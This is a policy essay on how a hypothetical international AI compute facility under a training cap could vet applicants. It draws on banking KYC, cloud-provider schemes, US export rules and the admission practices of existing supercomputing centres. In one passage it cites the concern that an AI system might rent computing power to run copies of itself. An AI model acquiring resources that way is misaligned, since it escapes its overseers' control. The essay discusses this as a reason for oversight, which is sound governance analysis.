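# Vetting applicants for access to an international AI compute facility

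## What vetting is for and who applies

Vetting means finding out who is asking for something sensitive, what they intend to do with it and who stands behind the request. Banks vet people who want to open accounts, and export-control officials vet foreign buyers of certain machines. The sensitive good here is computing power for artificial intelligence. Several proposals for slowing AI development would have governments limit how much of it anyone may use to train a model, and some would let states that accept the limit use AI infrastructure for the work that remains legal. One way to do this is through a shared computing centre ("the facility"), run by or for several states. Its operator would need a way to decide whom to let in.

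No international AI compute facility exists, and neither does the international cap on AI training that it would operate under. But people have long experience with similar work, especially in banking, and there are a growing number of proposals.

### Compute, caps and pooling

Compute is the processing power needed to train or run an AI model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic calculation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for the top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years. The paper argues for regulating compute because a regulator can measure it before a model exists, whereas tests of a finished model miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

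A cap on frontier training limits by law the FLOP that may be used to train one of the largest and most capable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty built around such a cap. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The paper estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so training it again would be illegal under the treaty. The treaty would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

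An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would take about eighteen days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A laboratory with a legal project could therefore easily need more computing power than it may keep on its own premises, and would have to use a monitored site.

One argument for sharing such a site is that access to AI infrastructure for allowed use could help draw countries into the treaty, a benefit Scher and colleagues mention. Another is that frontier training has already become too expensive for universities, open-source groups, start-ups and almost all companies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper presents pooled funding as an alternative to leaving such training to big technology firms or single states. This cost argument is somewhat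 weaker under a low cap, since the permitted runs are much smaller than frontier ones. The cap doesn't weaken the first argument, which matters for vetting because a state that joined in exchange for access will expect its people to be admitted.

Most existing plans for pooled compute have other aims. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguished five concepts called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, and found no consistent view of such a body's purpose. The plan closest to a facility under a cap is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). It proposed a single institution with sole permission to develop advanced AI, while its member states enforced a moratorium on everyone else. MAGIC would distribute benefits among the signatories, which is different from giving applicants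 time on the machines.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) proposes spending €30–35 billion over three years on a European-led research institution, mostly on data centres, and renting out spare capacity to private companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies combine their computing power because, by its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. Both proposals involve building advanced models, which a cap would restrict.

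Governments have meanwhile begun to pool compute, with no cap expected soon. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes EuroHPC as already combining publicly owned supercomputers across its member states and offering them for AI training. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched a joint non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews reported in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* that the seven were considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year for five years, enough to keep about 11,400 chips running day and night. A consortium open to other states would hold the public capacity, and an advisory committee still has to help write the rules for allocating it.

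*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements policy by policy, and none of them includes both customer checks for compute providers and moving chips together into monitored facilities. Two include customer checks. One of these is the regime proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which would impose the checks on commercial cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Only the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would move chips into monitored facilities.

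### Four kinds of applicant

Who would have to apply depends on the threshold. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed checks for American cloud companies and suggested starting at the scale of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. They expected this threshold to cover a handful of models. A limit of sixteen chips would require university departments, and conceivably single researchers, to apply. Scher and colleagues note that the compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year, so the people running a cap would come under pressure to lower it, and more people would then have to apply.

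A state might apply through its health ministry to train a model on medical records in a language that commercial developers neglect. A university might apply on behalf of a climate group that includes several visiting scholars on foreign grants. Other applicants might include a two-year-old drug-discovery company with investors in four countries, or a doctoral student applying individually to try out a safety technique on a mid-sized model.

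The same form would not work for all of these applicants. Egan and Heim sketched one for corporate customers of cloud providers, with lines for proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, directors, board members and tax number, followed by the birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of each key person and owner. The drug company can fill it in, but the ministry has no certificate of incorporation or shareholders, and the minister's home address would be of no use to the checker. The checker needs to know whether the state is keeping to the agreement, and whether the ministry will use the machines itself or pass them to the army.

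A university applying for its climate group can provide a charter and a list of governors, but the governors won't use the facility. The risk lies with the group's members, whoever pays them, and whoever joins next term. A student applying on her own has to leave half the form blank because she has no organization to describe. Her passport confirms her name, but not whether the project is her own.

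Petropoulos and colleagues already treat applicants differently by type. Under their blueprint, states can be full or partial members. The institution could refuse companies from full-member countries if they have worrying ties to governments outside the circle of trust or are on European sanctions lists. Universities and businesses from non-member countries could join specific programmes under strict security rules.

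### Checks that began in banks

This kind of work is usually called know-your-customer, or KYC. The name comes from banking, where governments imposed KYC to stop criminals and terrorists from moving money. Egan and Heim describe what American law requires of a bank. The bank must identify the customer and its beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control it. It must also assess the risk of serving that customer and, where the risk is higher, investigate more deeply, which is called enhanced due diligence. Once the account is open, the bank must keep monitoring it and report suspicious activity to the government.

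Most of these duties transfer easily to compute. In Al Ramiah and colleagues' version, the provider verifies the user's identity, records the intended project, checks names against international watchlists, links every hour of use to an identity and reports unusual requests to a regulator. Risk rating would let the facility treat a student's small run on public data differently from a request near the cap by a company that was unknown a year ago.

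In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury, regulates the banks, investigates, and collects the reports. Internationally, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the standard in 40 recommendations. These take effect when member countries write them into law, and FATF does not check customers itself. It also publishes a list of jurisdictions with dangerously weak safeguards (North Korea, Iran and Myanmar as of August 2023) and calls on members to apply enhanced due diligence to anyone from those jurisdictions.

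KYC has a mixed record in finance, although Al Ramiah and colleagues call KYC for compute a natural extension of its success there. Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985 American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and banks largely ignored them, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston caused reporting to rise sharply. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite TD Bank's $1.3 billion fine in 2024, for systemic failures in its customer checks, to show how seriously authorities take enforcement, but the case also shows that the checks failed at a large and closely regulated bank.

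The facility would also be structured differently. American banks check their customers, the Treasury supervises the banks, and FATF sets standards from outside. At the facility, member governments would own the machines, write the rules and be among the applicants.

### Vetting and inspection

Vetting examines who is applying for access and on whose behalf, while workload inspection examines what the machines are running. Koopmanschap and Barten class customer checks and user licences as authorisation, and separately list on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measuring devices on or around the chips as ways to verify chip activity.

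Vetting is needed even if inspection can keep every run under the compute cap, partly because inspectors have to know which runs to add together. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a user could split one large training run into many small ones, each under the limit. To add these up, the facility has to know which accounts belong to the same people, and it can't learn that from power meters. Vetting also matters because people can do harm with runs well below any cap. Egan and Heim point to specialised models that need little compute and still raise concerns about biochemical weapons. An outside observer may have trouble telling whether a user is searching for medicines or poisons.

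Inspection is just as necessary as vetting, since a university whose paperwork is in order can still run something forbidden. The two overlap on the declared purpose, which the applicant states on the form and which can later be compared with how the machines are actually used. Egan and Heim consider verifying this purpose the hard part. A provider can readily check a company's identity against registries, but some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data.

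### Three ways to get it wrong

The facility can admit an impostor, such as someone who applies in the name of a real professor. It can admit a front, an applicant that acts for a hidden principal (the person, firm or state that would actually benefit). It can also refuse a legitimate applicant.

Better identity checks will catch more impostors, because an impostor's papers are false. They do little against a front company, which really exists and has a genuine certificate of incorporation. To catch a front, the checker has to look at the company's money, who controls it and how it behaves, and these checks are where honest people start to be refused. Egan and Heim's list of possible warning signs includes directors or senior managers with current posts at research institutions in a "country of concern", and large flows of data to or from such a country. These signs could well help to expose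 a front, but they also describe many ordinary scientists.

The list has another problem for an international facility, because Egan and Heim wrote it for American policy, mainly with China in mind. In the treaty from Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead the coalition together, so the country of concern might partly own the facility.

A wrongful refusal would also do more harm here than in banking, where a rejected customer can try another bank. Under a sixteen-chip limit, a researcher whom the facility turns away may have no other lawful place to do the work, and her government may question why it joined.

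### Metered access

All of this would be harder if states handed out chips instead of time on chips. Egan and Heim make this comparison in arguing for cloud controls over blunter export bans. Once a chip has gone abroad, the exporter can't get it back or control its use, and a buyer can combine small, harmless-looking lots into a large cluster. A cloud provider can restrict or cut off a remote user's access at any time. It also already knows how much computing each customer has used, because it bills by the chip-hour and can convert hours into FLOP. (The US government has proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers, though with cyberattacks in mind.) If the facility's staff discovered an impostor in the third week, the impostor would lose the rest of the allocation, and the staff would know roughly how large a model three weeks of use could have produced.

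Closing a user's account would not take back a model whose weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, the user had already copied. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss a remedy called model locking, in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and the model runs outside the authorised environment only if an oversight body releases a key. Model locking depends on secure hardware that they expect to need one to five years of research, and it would not stop the original developer from misusing the model inside the authorised environment.

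## Starting from the rules written for cloud providers

Cloud companies already rent chips by the hour to customers they have never met, so the rules written for them are the closest models for a facility's own rules. The best-developed ones are American. Egan and Heim proposed a scheme in 2023, and the Department of Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024. A much tougher rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026 and is the only one of the three that is binding.

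### Egan and Heim's scheme

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would add up each customer's computing over time and start its checks before the total reached a threshold, perhaps with warnings at 50% and 80%. A customer who reached the threshold unchecked would lose access. Egan and Heim expected this to be rare, because training a model on the scale of GPT-4 takes thousands of scarce chips and tens of millions of dollars, and a customer has to negotiate such a large order with a sales team before the work begins. They also expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or clearly above it.

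If the cap were as low as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, many more customers would be close to it. Egan and Heim also note that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the final training run, since developers try things and start again. A group planning a run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the level at which the treaty requires approval, could therefore use as much as 2 × 10^22 FLOP in all. The facility would have to decide whether its threshold applied to a single training run or to an account's total use.

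The provider would also keep a file on each customer above the threshold. It would check the company papers and personal details on the form against government registries, record in outline what the computing was for, and look into anyone to whom the customer sublet capacity. After admission, it would watch for purchases that outgrew the stated project, or for usage that looked like training when the customer had promised only to run a finished model. Egan and Heim want providers to confirm that a legitimate legal entity is responsible for every account, partly because an AI system might try to rent computing power for itself, perhaps to run copies of itself.

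The provider would then compare the file with a "high-risk" profile supplied by the government. Part of the profile consists of lists, such as the US sanctions list and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters may supply only with a licence. Other parts call for judgement. A customer might have no clear source of funding, in which case the provider could demand an explanation and cut off access if none came. Another customer might ask for far more computing power than the leading models of the day normally need.

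A match with the profile would lead to a report to the government, not an automatic refusal. Egan and Heim wanted to change the export rules to ban only organisations on the Entity List. They opposed a bill of July 2023 that would have stopped Chinese users from renting controlled chips altogether, arguing that American cloud companies would lose customers and China would concentrate on building its own capacity. They thought the government should first find out who was renting what. Gathering information first would also suit a new facility, which would have no past applicants to judge by.

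Providers would keep a record of each decision to supply or deny computing above the threshold. The records of denials may be more useful than those of approvals, because a refused applicant can reapply under a new name. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to share information so that a customer couldn't hide a large project by splitting it among several of them. American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals. One remedy they suggest is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. A single facility would have all its account records in one place, so it would need the method only when sharing information with outside providers.

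### The January 2024 proposal

Egan and Heim suggested a light check on every cloud customer and a thorough one near the frontier. The light check already had a legal basis. In January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers. It told the Secretary of Commerce to propose identity checks that the companies renting out servers would run on their customers. These companies sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), computing capacity on which customers run their own software. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also addressed foreign customers who train large models.

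The proposed rule of January 2024 combined the two. Every American IaaS provider would have had to write and maintain a customer identification program suited to its business, which the National Law Review compares to the information banks hold under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Providers would have used the program to determine which customers were foreign and verify their identities. This part had no compute threshold, so it would have covered a foreign student renting one server for a weekend as well as a laboratory renting thousands of chips. Providers would have had to ask every customer for some information, because they couldn't otherwise tell which ones were foreign.

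The Department of Commerce's draft would also have required American providers to make sure that their foreign resellers, companies abroad that buy American capacity and sell it on, ran identification programs. Providers could have sought an exemption if they had an adequate program for deterring abuse. Providers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The Secretary could have ordered "special measures" to restrict or close off accounts for particular foreign persons or whole jurisdictions.

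Commerce had not made the rule final by March 2025, when AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, listed it as a proposal. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, including the instruction behind the training reports. It is unclear whether Commerce ever formally withdrew the rest of the proposal. The facility can use the proposal as a detailed draft of an identity check for every account, but there is no experience of running that check to learn from.

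### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule now in force grew out of export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since October 2022, but those companies could still rent time on the same chips abroad. National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of the chips as data centres there began selling computing power to China. For certain chip sales to China itself, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register had already required the recipient to run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The November rule addresses the same concern at data centres in the rest of the world.

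The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Department of Commerce, issued the rule, although BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while the agency collects comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), one of many guides law firms have written for clients.

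Its central provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives restricted customers access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. A customer is restricted if the company or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, and there are no general licence exceptions.

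BIS set its threshold in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is just over 15,800. BIS didn't translate the threshold into hardware, but National Law Review estimates that a data centre would cross it with 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s. Five full racks of B200s would also be enough.

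The 757 H100s are about 47 times the sixteen chips that the treaty from Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored site. At 40% of their top speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the treaty bans training, in a little over five weeks, and the American rule would not apply to them. TPP measures the computing power a customer can use at one moment, but a cap on training limits the total used, so the facility would also need a running count like Egan and Heim's.

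**Linked data centres.** The rule adds up data centres that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as one system, even if the only link is digital, so a company can't stay below the threshold by spreading its chips over several buildings. A facility with halls in four member states would need a provision like this from the start.

The lawyers describe the computing-power count differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power for a single restricted company, while National Law Review refers to restricted companies in the plural. If the plural is right, ten modest customers could together put a data centre over the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises clients to raise the counting method in their comments.

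A company registered in Singapore with a Singaporean board is still a restricted customer if its ultimate parent is based in Shenzhen. The rule also covers computing power supplied "for" a restricted company through someone else, which K&L Gates' *BIS Targets Remote Access To Advanced Computing* (2026) describes as indirect access through an intermediary. Katten adds that this includes customers who train models for restricted companies or provide models to them. A Malaysian start-up with no Chinese owners would therefore be covered if it trained a large model for a client in Beijing.

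Like Egan and Heim's form, the headquarters test suits firms and not much else.

The rule puts much of the work on chip sellers. Before a sale, the seller must obtain information from the foreign data centre about how it checks its own customers, and be able to show that information to BIS. Those checks must cover whether persons in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. This test is broader than the one for whether a licence is needed. A Chinese investor's small stake in a Dutch company doesn't put the company's ultimate parent in China, but the data centre has to know about the stake, and the wording that National Law Review quotes sets no minimum size.

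If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the seller must treat this as a red flag. Unless the seller can resolve it, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use. The regulations already define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The arrangement works without BIS sending an inspector to Johor to ask the questions, because the data centre wants the chips and the seller won't ship them without answers.

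A data centre could install chips for local hospitals and later rent them to a restricted company. K&L Gates explains that the owner or operator would then need BIS's authorisation, even though the chips hadn't moved. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that sellers who ship without a licence must, in specified circumstances, warn buyers about this requirement. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

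The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, if the systems contain no generative models and companies report using the exclusion. It also removes the validated end-user programme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Objections and replies

Most criticism of the 2026 rule so far comes from law firms whose clients have to comply with it, so they are likely to focus on its burdens and doubtful authority. Some of the objections are older than the rule, and Egan and Heim raised several against their own scheme.

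**Privacy.** Egan and Heim expect a backlash against any check that exposes customers' data or models, and cite the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI as an example of how the technology industry reacts. They argue that a provider can learn a good deal without inspecting either. It knows how many chip-hours a customer buys and how the customer wants the chips connected, and these tend to differ between training a model and running one. This is a fair answer about code and data, but it doesn't address the privacy of the home addresses and identity numbers in the customer's file.

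The 2026 rule makes that second problem worse, because information about a data centre's customers can pass to a chip supplier and from there to the American government. A German drug company that rents chips in Thailand might not expect this. The facility could keep its files in-house and tell member governments only whether an applicant had passed, though a government that suspected an applicant was a front company would ask for more information.

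The rule applies to data centres worldwide, including those that no American owns or runs, because the legal connection is the chip. Morrison Foerster points out that there is no minimum share of American content, so a foreign-made server containing a covered American chip is still subject to the rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS appears to be claiming authority over a service that foreigners provide to other foreigners.

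BIS answers that it is bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments, which companies could otherwise get around by renting in a third country. The gap is real, because a company that rents a thousand chips in Malaysia can train much the same model as one that owns them. But if Egan and Heim are right that a rental is easier to control than a sale, there is less reason to treat the two alike. Katten notes, however, that American chips remain legal in allied countries' data centres, and that the licence requirement applies only above the threshold.

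The alignment is also incomplete because, according to National Law Review, the rule's terms don't cover data centres inside the United States, where the chips haven't been exported. As far as this rule goes, a Chinese company that needs a licensed supplier to rent chips in Kuala Lumpur could rent the same chips in Virginia without one.

**Lost business.** Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who value privacy would move to countries with looser rules and American providers would lose their lead. They hoped to limit this by checking only the very largest customers and by persuading other countries to adopt the same scheme, if necessary by threatening to withhold chips. The 2026 rule applies to the chips in every foreign country, so moving from Malaysia to Brazil doesn't help a restricted customer. Switching to chips without American technology might help,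 and Egan and Heim feared that a blanket ban would push customers to do that.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may need to know their customers' customers, that existing contracts may give them no right to this information, and that they should prepare for interrupted services and lost revenue. The facility could include a right to request this information from its first contract. Under a strict cap, it would also have less reason to worry about customers leaving.

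**Legal authority** seems to merit the most attention from anyone drafting a founding treaty. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export-control law, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. BIS has now acted without the bill, which the outgoing Congress itself described as an expansion of authority.

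BIS also maintains that part of the ban dates from October 2023, when a rule restricted exports of chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads this to include chips that stay in a third country if a Chinese company is the data centre's main user, which it judges by a 50 percent test. On this reading, some rentals that companies had believed lawful were violations all along. National Law Review ridicules the argument, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable.

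The better defence of the new section is that it requires a licence for exporting or transferring a chip, which BIS plainly may regulate, and treats the rental as the use that triggers this requirement. Wiley Rein takes a middle position, that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud services without wholly overturning it. The distinction between regulating the chip and regulating the rental may satisfy a court, but it would be a poor foundation for an international facility. The facility's members could avoid the argument by giving it the power to check, refuse and cut off applicants in the treaty that creates it.

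### What the facility could copy

US officials chose the restricted countries from a list of US arms embargoes, and the chip suppliers who enforce the rule answer to the US government. A facility run jointly by the United States and China could hardly bar every company with a Chinese parent. Its members would need grounds for suspicion that apply equally to all of them, such as a parent company in a state that has refused or broken the cap. Many of the rule's procedures would still work with a different list of countries.

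| Element | Origin | Could the facility copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running total of each customer's FLOP, with early warnings | 2023 scheme | Yes. The billing records supply the data, but the threshold would have to be far lower. |
| File on identity, ownership and purpose | 2023 scheme | Yes for firms. States, universities and individuals need other forms. |
| High-risk profile | 2023 scheme | In part. Unclear funding and oversized requests are useful signs anywhere; American lists and "countries of concern" are not neutral. |
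| Records of approvals and refusals | 2023 scheme | Yes. |
| Identity check for every account, whatever its size | 2024 proposal | Yes, though the proposal offers no evidence of how well it works. |
| Duties on resellers | 2024 proposal | Yes, if the facility allows resale. It could also forbid it. |
| Threshold of 12,000,000 TPP | 2026 rule | No. A customer below it could break the treaty's training limit within weeks. |
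| Adding up linked data centres | 2026 rule | Yes, across all the facility's sites. |
| Ultimate-parent test | 2026 rule | The method, yes. The list of countries, no. |
| Presumption against those who withhold information | 2026 rule | Yes, with a chance for the applicant to explain. Some may be unable to answer because their own law forbids it. |
| Enforcement through chip suppliers | 2026 rule | No. The power belongs to the United States, so the facility would need its own under the treaty. |

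## Setting entry rules and assigning the checks

Publicly funded supercomputing centres come closer than cloud companies to what the facility would do. They give free machine time to people their funders want to help, and they already have application forms, deadlines and reviewers. But their reviews are mainly meant to stop weak projects from wasting scarce machine time, and they put much less effort into finding out who is behind the good projects.

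### How existing centres admit users

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU) is the EU body that buys supercomputers together with participating states. It controls 35% to 50% of the time on them, depending on the class of machine, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Applicants must be established or located in an eligible country. For machines acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU lists 44 countries and territories, from Iceland to Tunisia. Eligibility also depends on who paid for the machine. After the UK left the EU, its researchers could still apply to use supercomputers funded by an older EU research programme.

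Companies can apply through EuroHPC's AI Factories, which combine AI supercomputers with expert help. In the Playground mode, which is for beginners, staff take applications in order of arrival, check eligibility and technical soundness, and decide within two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). For up to 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days. Companies that want more use the Large Scale mode, in which evaluators compare projects after each of two monthly cut-off dates. Two days is long enough to look a company up in a register but too short to trace its shares through holding companies in three countries, a check the Playground call doesn't include.

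UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, runs the calls for applications to use the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's national group of supercomputers. A government department helps assess the applications. BriCS, a University of Bristol centre, operates the most powerful machine, Isambard-AI, but is not allowed to grant or extend anyone's time on it, according to BriCS's *Applying for Access*.

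Gateway, the smallest British route, gives up to 10,000 GPU-hours. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* requires the project lead to be under contract with an organisation until after the project ends, and each team member to have an official email address that shows their name. One member of the delivery team then reviews the application for novelty, useful results and fit with government priorities.

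The applicant's own institution answers the security questions. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* make the institution "wholly responsible" for obeying American and British export controls, and for following British research-security principles when it gives people access. The university relies on the accuracy of the institution's answers in any due-diligence assessment. BriCS explains that project leads can also invite users themselves, within the limits of their responsibilities. This arrangement would let a front company answer its own security check, though it may be reasonable for a machine used mainly by British academics.

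The American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), has supported over 800 research projects since its pilot began in 2024, and NSF, the American science funding agency, is now setting up a permanent operations centre for it. Applicants must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. The pilot doesn't require citizenship unless a particular machine's rules do (NAIRR Pilot, 2025). The application form for the first call served partly to match people to machines they could lawfully use. Some machines were at federal sites with their own restrictions, so the instructions asked for the citizenship of every team member who would need an account.

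NAIRR applicants describe their science, the resources and support they need, and their team in no more than three pages. NAIRR Pilot has no section on who funds or owns the applicant. According to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, start-ups and small businesses can apply if they have federal grants, so another agency has already done some review of them. NAIRR also publishes each project lead's name, institution and abstract, which takes little effort and means a professor could discover that someone has applied in her name.

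The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs a much smaller cluster. Its staff approve each project in advance, and the project lead can then add up to four collaborators without further approval. An approved project has no limit on GPU-hours, but the lead must report on it at three reviews a year. The centre judges projects on purpose as well as quality, admitting only research on making AI safer and excluding work that mainly makes models more capable. Its published rules don't mention checks on identity, ownership or sanctions. An international facility would need such checks, although staff who know most of their users may manage without them.

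### Who may apply

The simplest ground for admission is membership. Empire AI, a consortium of research institutions in New York, requires project leads to have a post at a member institution and live in the United States. Leads must also certify that each of their users meets the same conditions, according to Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources*. The facility's equivalent would be a list of states that have accepted the cap. Staff could check it in a minute, and states outside the treaty would have a reason to join. But a member state can keep to the cap while a company on its territory works for someone outside the treaty.

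EuroHPC's test, place of establishment, is better suited to firms and universities, but almost anyone can meet it by registering a company. The EU is more careful about who may join the consortia that will build and run its planned AI gigafactories. According to EuroHPC JU, the EU can exclude companies from non-participating states on security grounds, but will in principle lift the restriction for countries that sign a cooperation agreement. The facility could use similar agreements to admit universities from states that aren't ready to join.

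A researcher who applies alone may belong to no member institution and have no company to register. She could apply through a named sponsor, though the sponsor's assurance would be only as reliable as the checks behind it. On American research machines run under the ACCESS programme, the project lead already acts as a kind of sponsor, and must vet the project's users and attest that each username belongs to the intended person.

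The drafters could combine these tests. A state would qualify by accepting the cap, a firm or university by being established in such a state, and an individual through a sponsor there. They would still have to decide what connects a person to a country. NAISS (2026), the Swedish national supercomputing organisation, typically looks at what users do, which organisations they belong to and where they are, rather than their citizenship. An Iranian doctoral student in Uppsala can therefore use the machines if neither she nor her university is under sanctions, but she can't log in while visiting her family in Tehran, even through a VPN. The University of Bristol, by contrast, warns in its terms that special regulations control use by nationals of certain countries.

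Entry rules based on affiliation and location fit a cap better than rules based on citizenship, because the cap binds states and the organisations they control. Citizenship is weak evidence of who someone works for. A citizenship test would exclude emigrants who left a country because they opposed its government, and it wouldn't stop a local citizen whom that government pays.

### Whose exclusion list

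Once the facility decides which groups may apply, it still needs a way to bar particular people, organisations or countries. The Swedish centre must follow EU sanctions by law. It must also follow American export controls and sanctions, because it depends on American hardware and software and the purchase contracts impose those rules. CSC's *Export restrictions and sanctions* (2025) describes the same arrangement in Finland, where CSC is the national computing centre.

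The two sets of rules affect different people. In May 2026, NAISS listed comprehensive EU sanctions on Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, North Korea and several occupied regions of Ukraine. Its list of countries under significant American restrictions also included China and Cuba. The table applies different lists to five imaginary applicants who otherwise qualify. It leaves out sanctions on individual organisations and licences that can lift some restrictions.

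| Applicant | UN sanctions only | EU sanctions | American rules | Facility's own list, based on the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University in North Korea | Restricted | Barred | Barred | Barred if North Korea rejects the cap |
| University in Russia | Admitted | Barred or restricted | Barred or restricted | Depends on whether Russia keeps to the cap |
| Hospital in Cuba | Admitted | Admitted | Barred or needs a licence | Depends on whether Cuba keeps to the cap |
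| AI company in Shanghai | Admitted | Admitted, unless listed by name | Barred or needs a licence | Admitted if China keeps to the cap |
| Canadian company caught breaking the cap | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Barred |

UN member states must already apply the Security Council's sanctions, so the facility could hardly leave them out. But these sanctions would not be enough. The United States, China, Russia, France and the UK can each veto new ones, so the Council is unlikely to sanction any of those five countries, however badly they break the cap.

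If every member's list applied to every applicant, a government could shut a competitor out of the facility just by adding the company to its own list. The United States lists many Chinese technology companies, and China lists American companies, including arms manufacturers. If the two countries ran the facility together, each could block the applicants that the other had joined to help.

The facility's own list could include those who break the cap, lie on an application or pass their access to someone else. Members would have to agree on who can add a name, what evidence a listing requires and how a listed applicant can appeal. The list would be empty on the first day, so relying on it alone would be rash.

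A workable rule would be to refuse anyone under UN sanctions or on the facility's own list, and to require staff to inquire further about anyone listed by a single member. American chip suppliers could still undo this rule through their contracts, as they do in Sweden and Finland. To prevent this, the founding treaty would have to commit the supplier states to exempting the facility from their own lists.

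Someone also has to check applicants' names against sanctions lists. CSC and NAISS rely first on users' own declarations that they are not on any such list. NAISS may also run its own screening, and CSC requires project managers to ensure that no project member is listed. The wording of a declaration can exclude people unintentionally. CSC's users confirm that they aren't affiliated with organisations that operate in sanctioned countries, while NAISS asks about organisations that are themselves subject to sanctions or export restrictions. As written, CSC's declaration would exclude an employee of an aid agency with an office in Minsk, but NAISS's would not.

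### More compute, more checks

Existing centres review larger requests more closely. In Britain, one staff member reviews each Gateway application. For the Innovator route, which offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours and closed in January 2026, UKRI (2025) used two outside reviewers. An independent panel assessed requests for 200,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours under the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025). But the extra reviewers mostly judge the science, so a front company with a good scientist could do well at every level.

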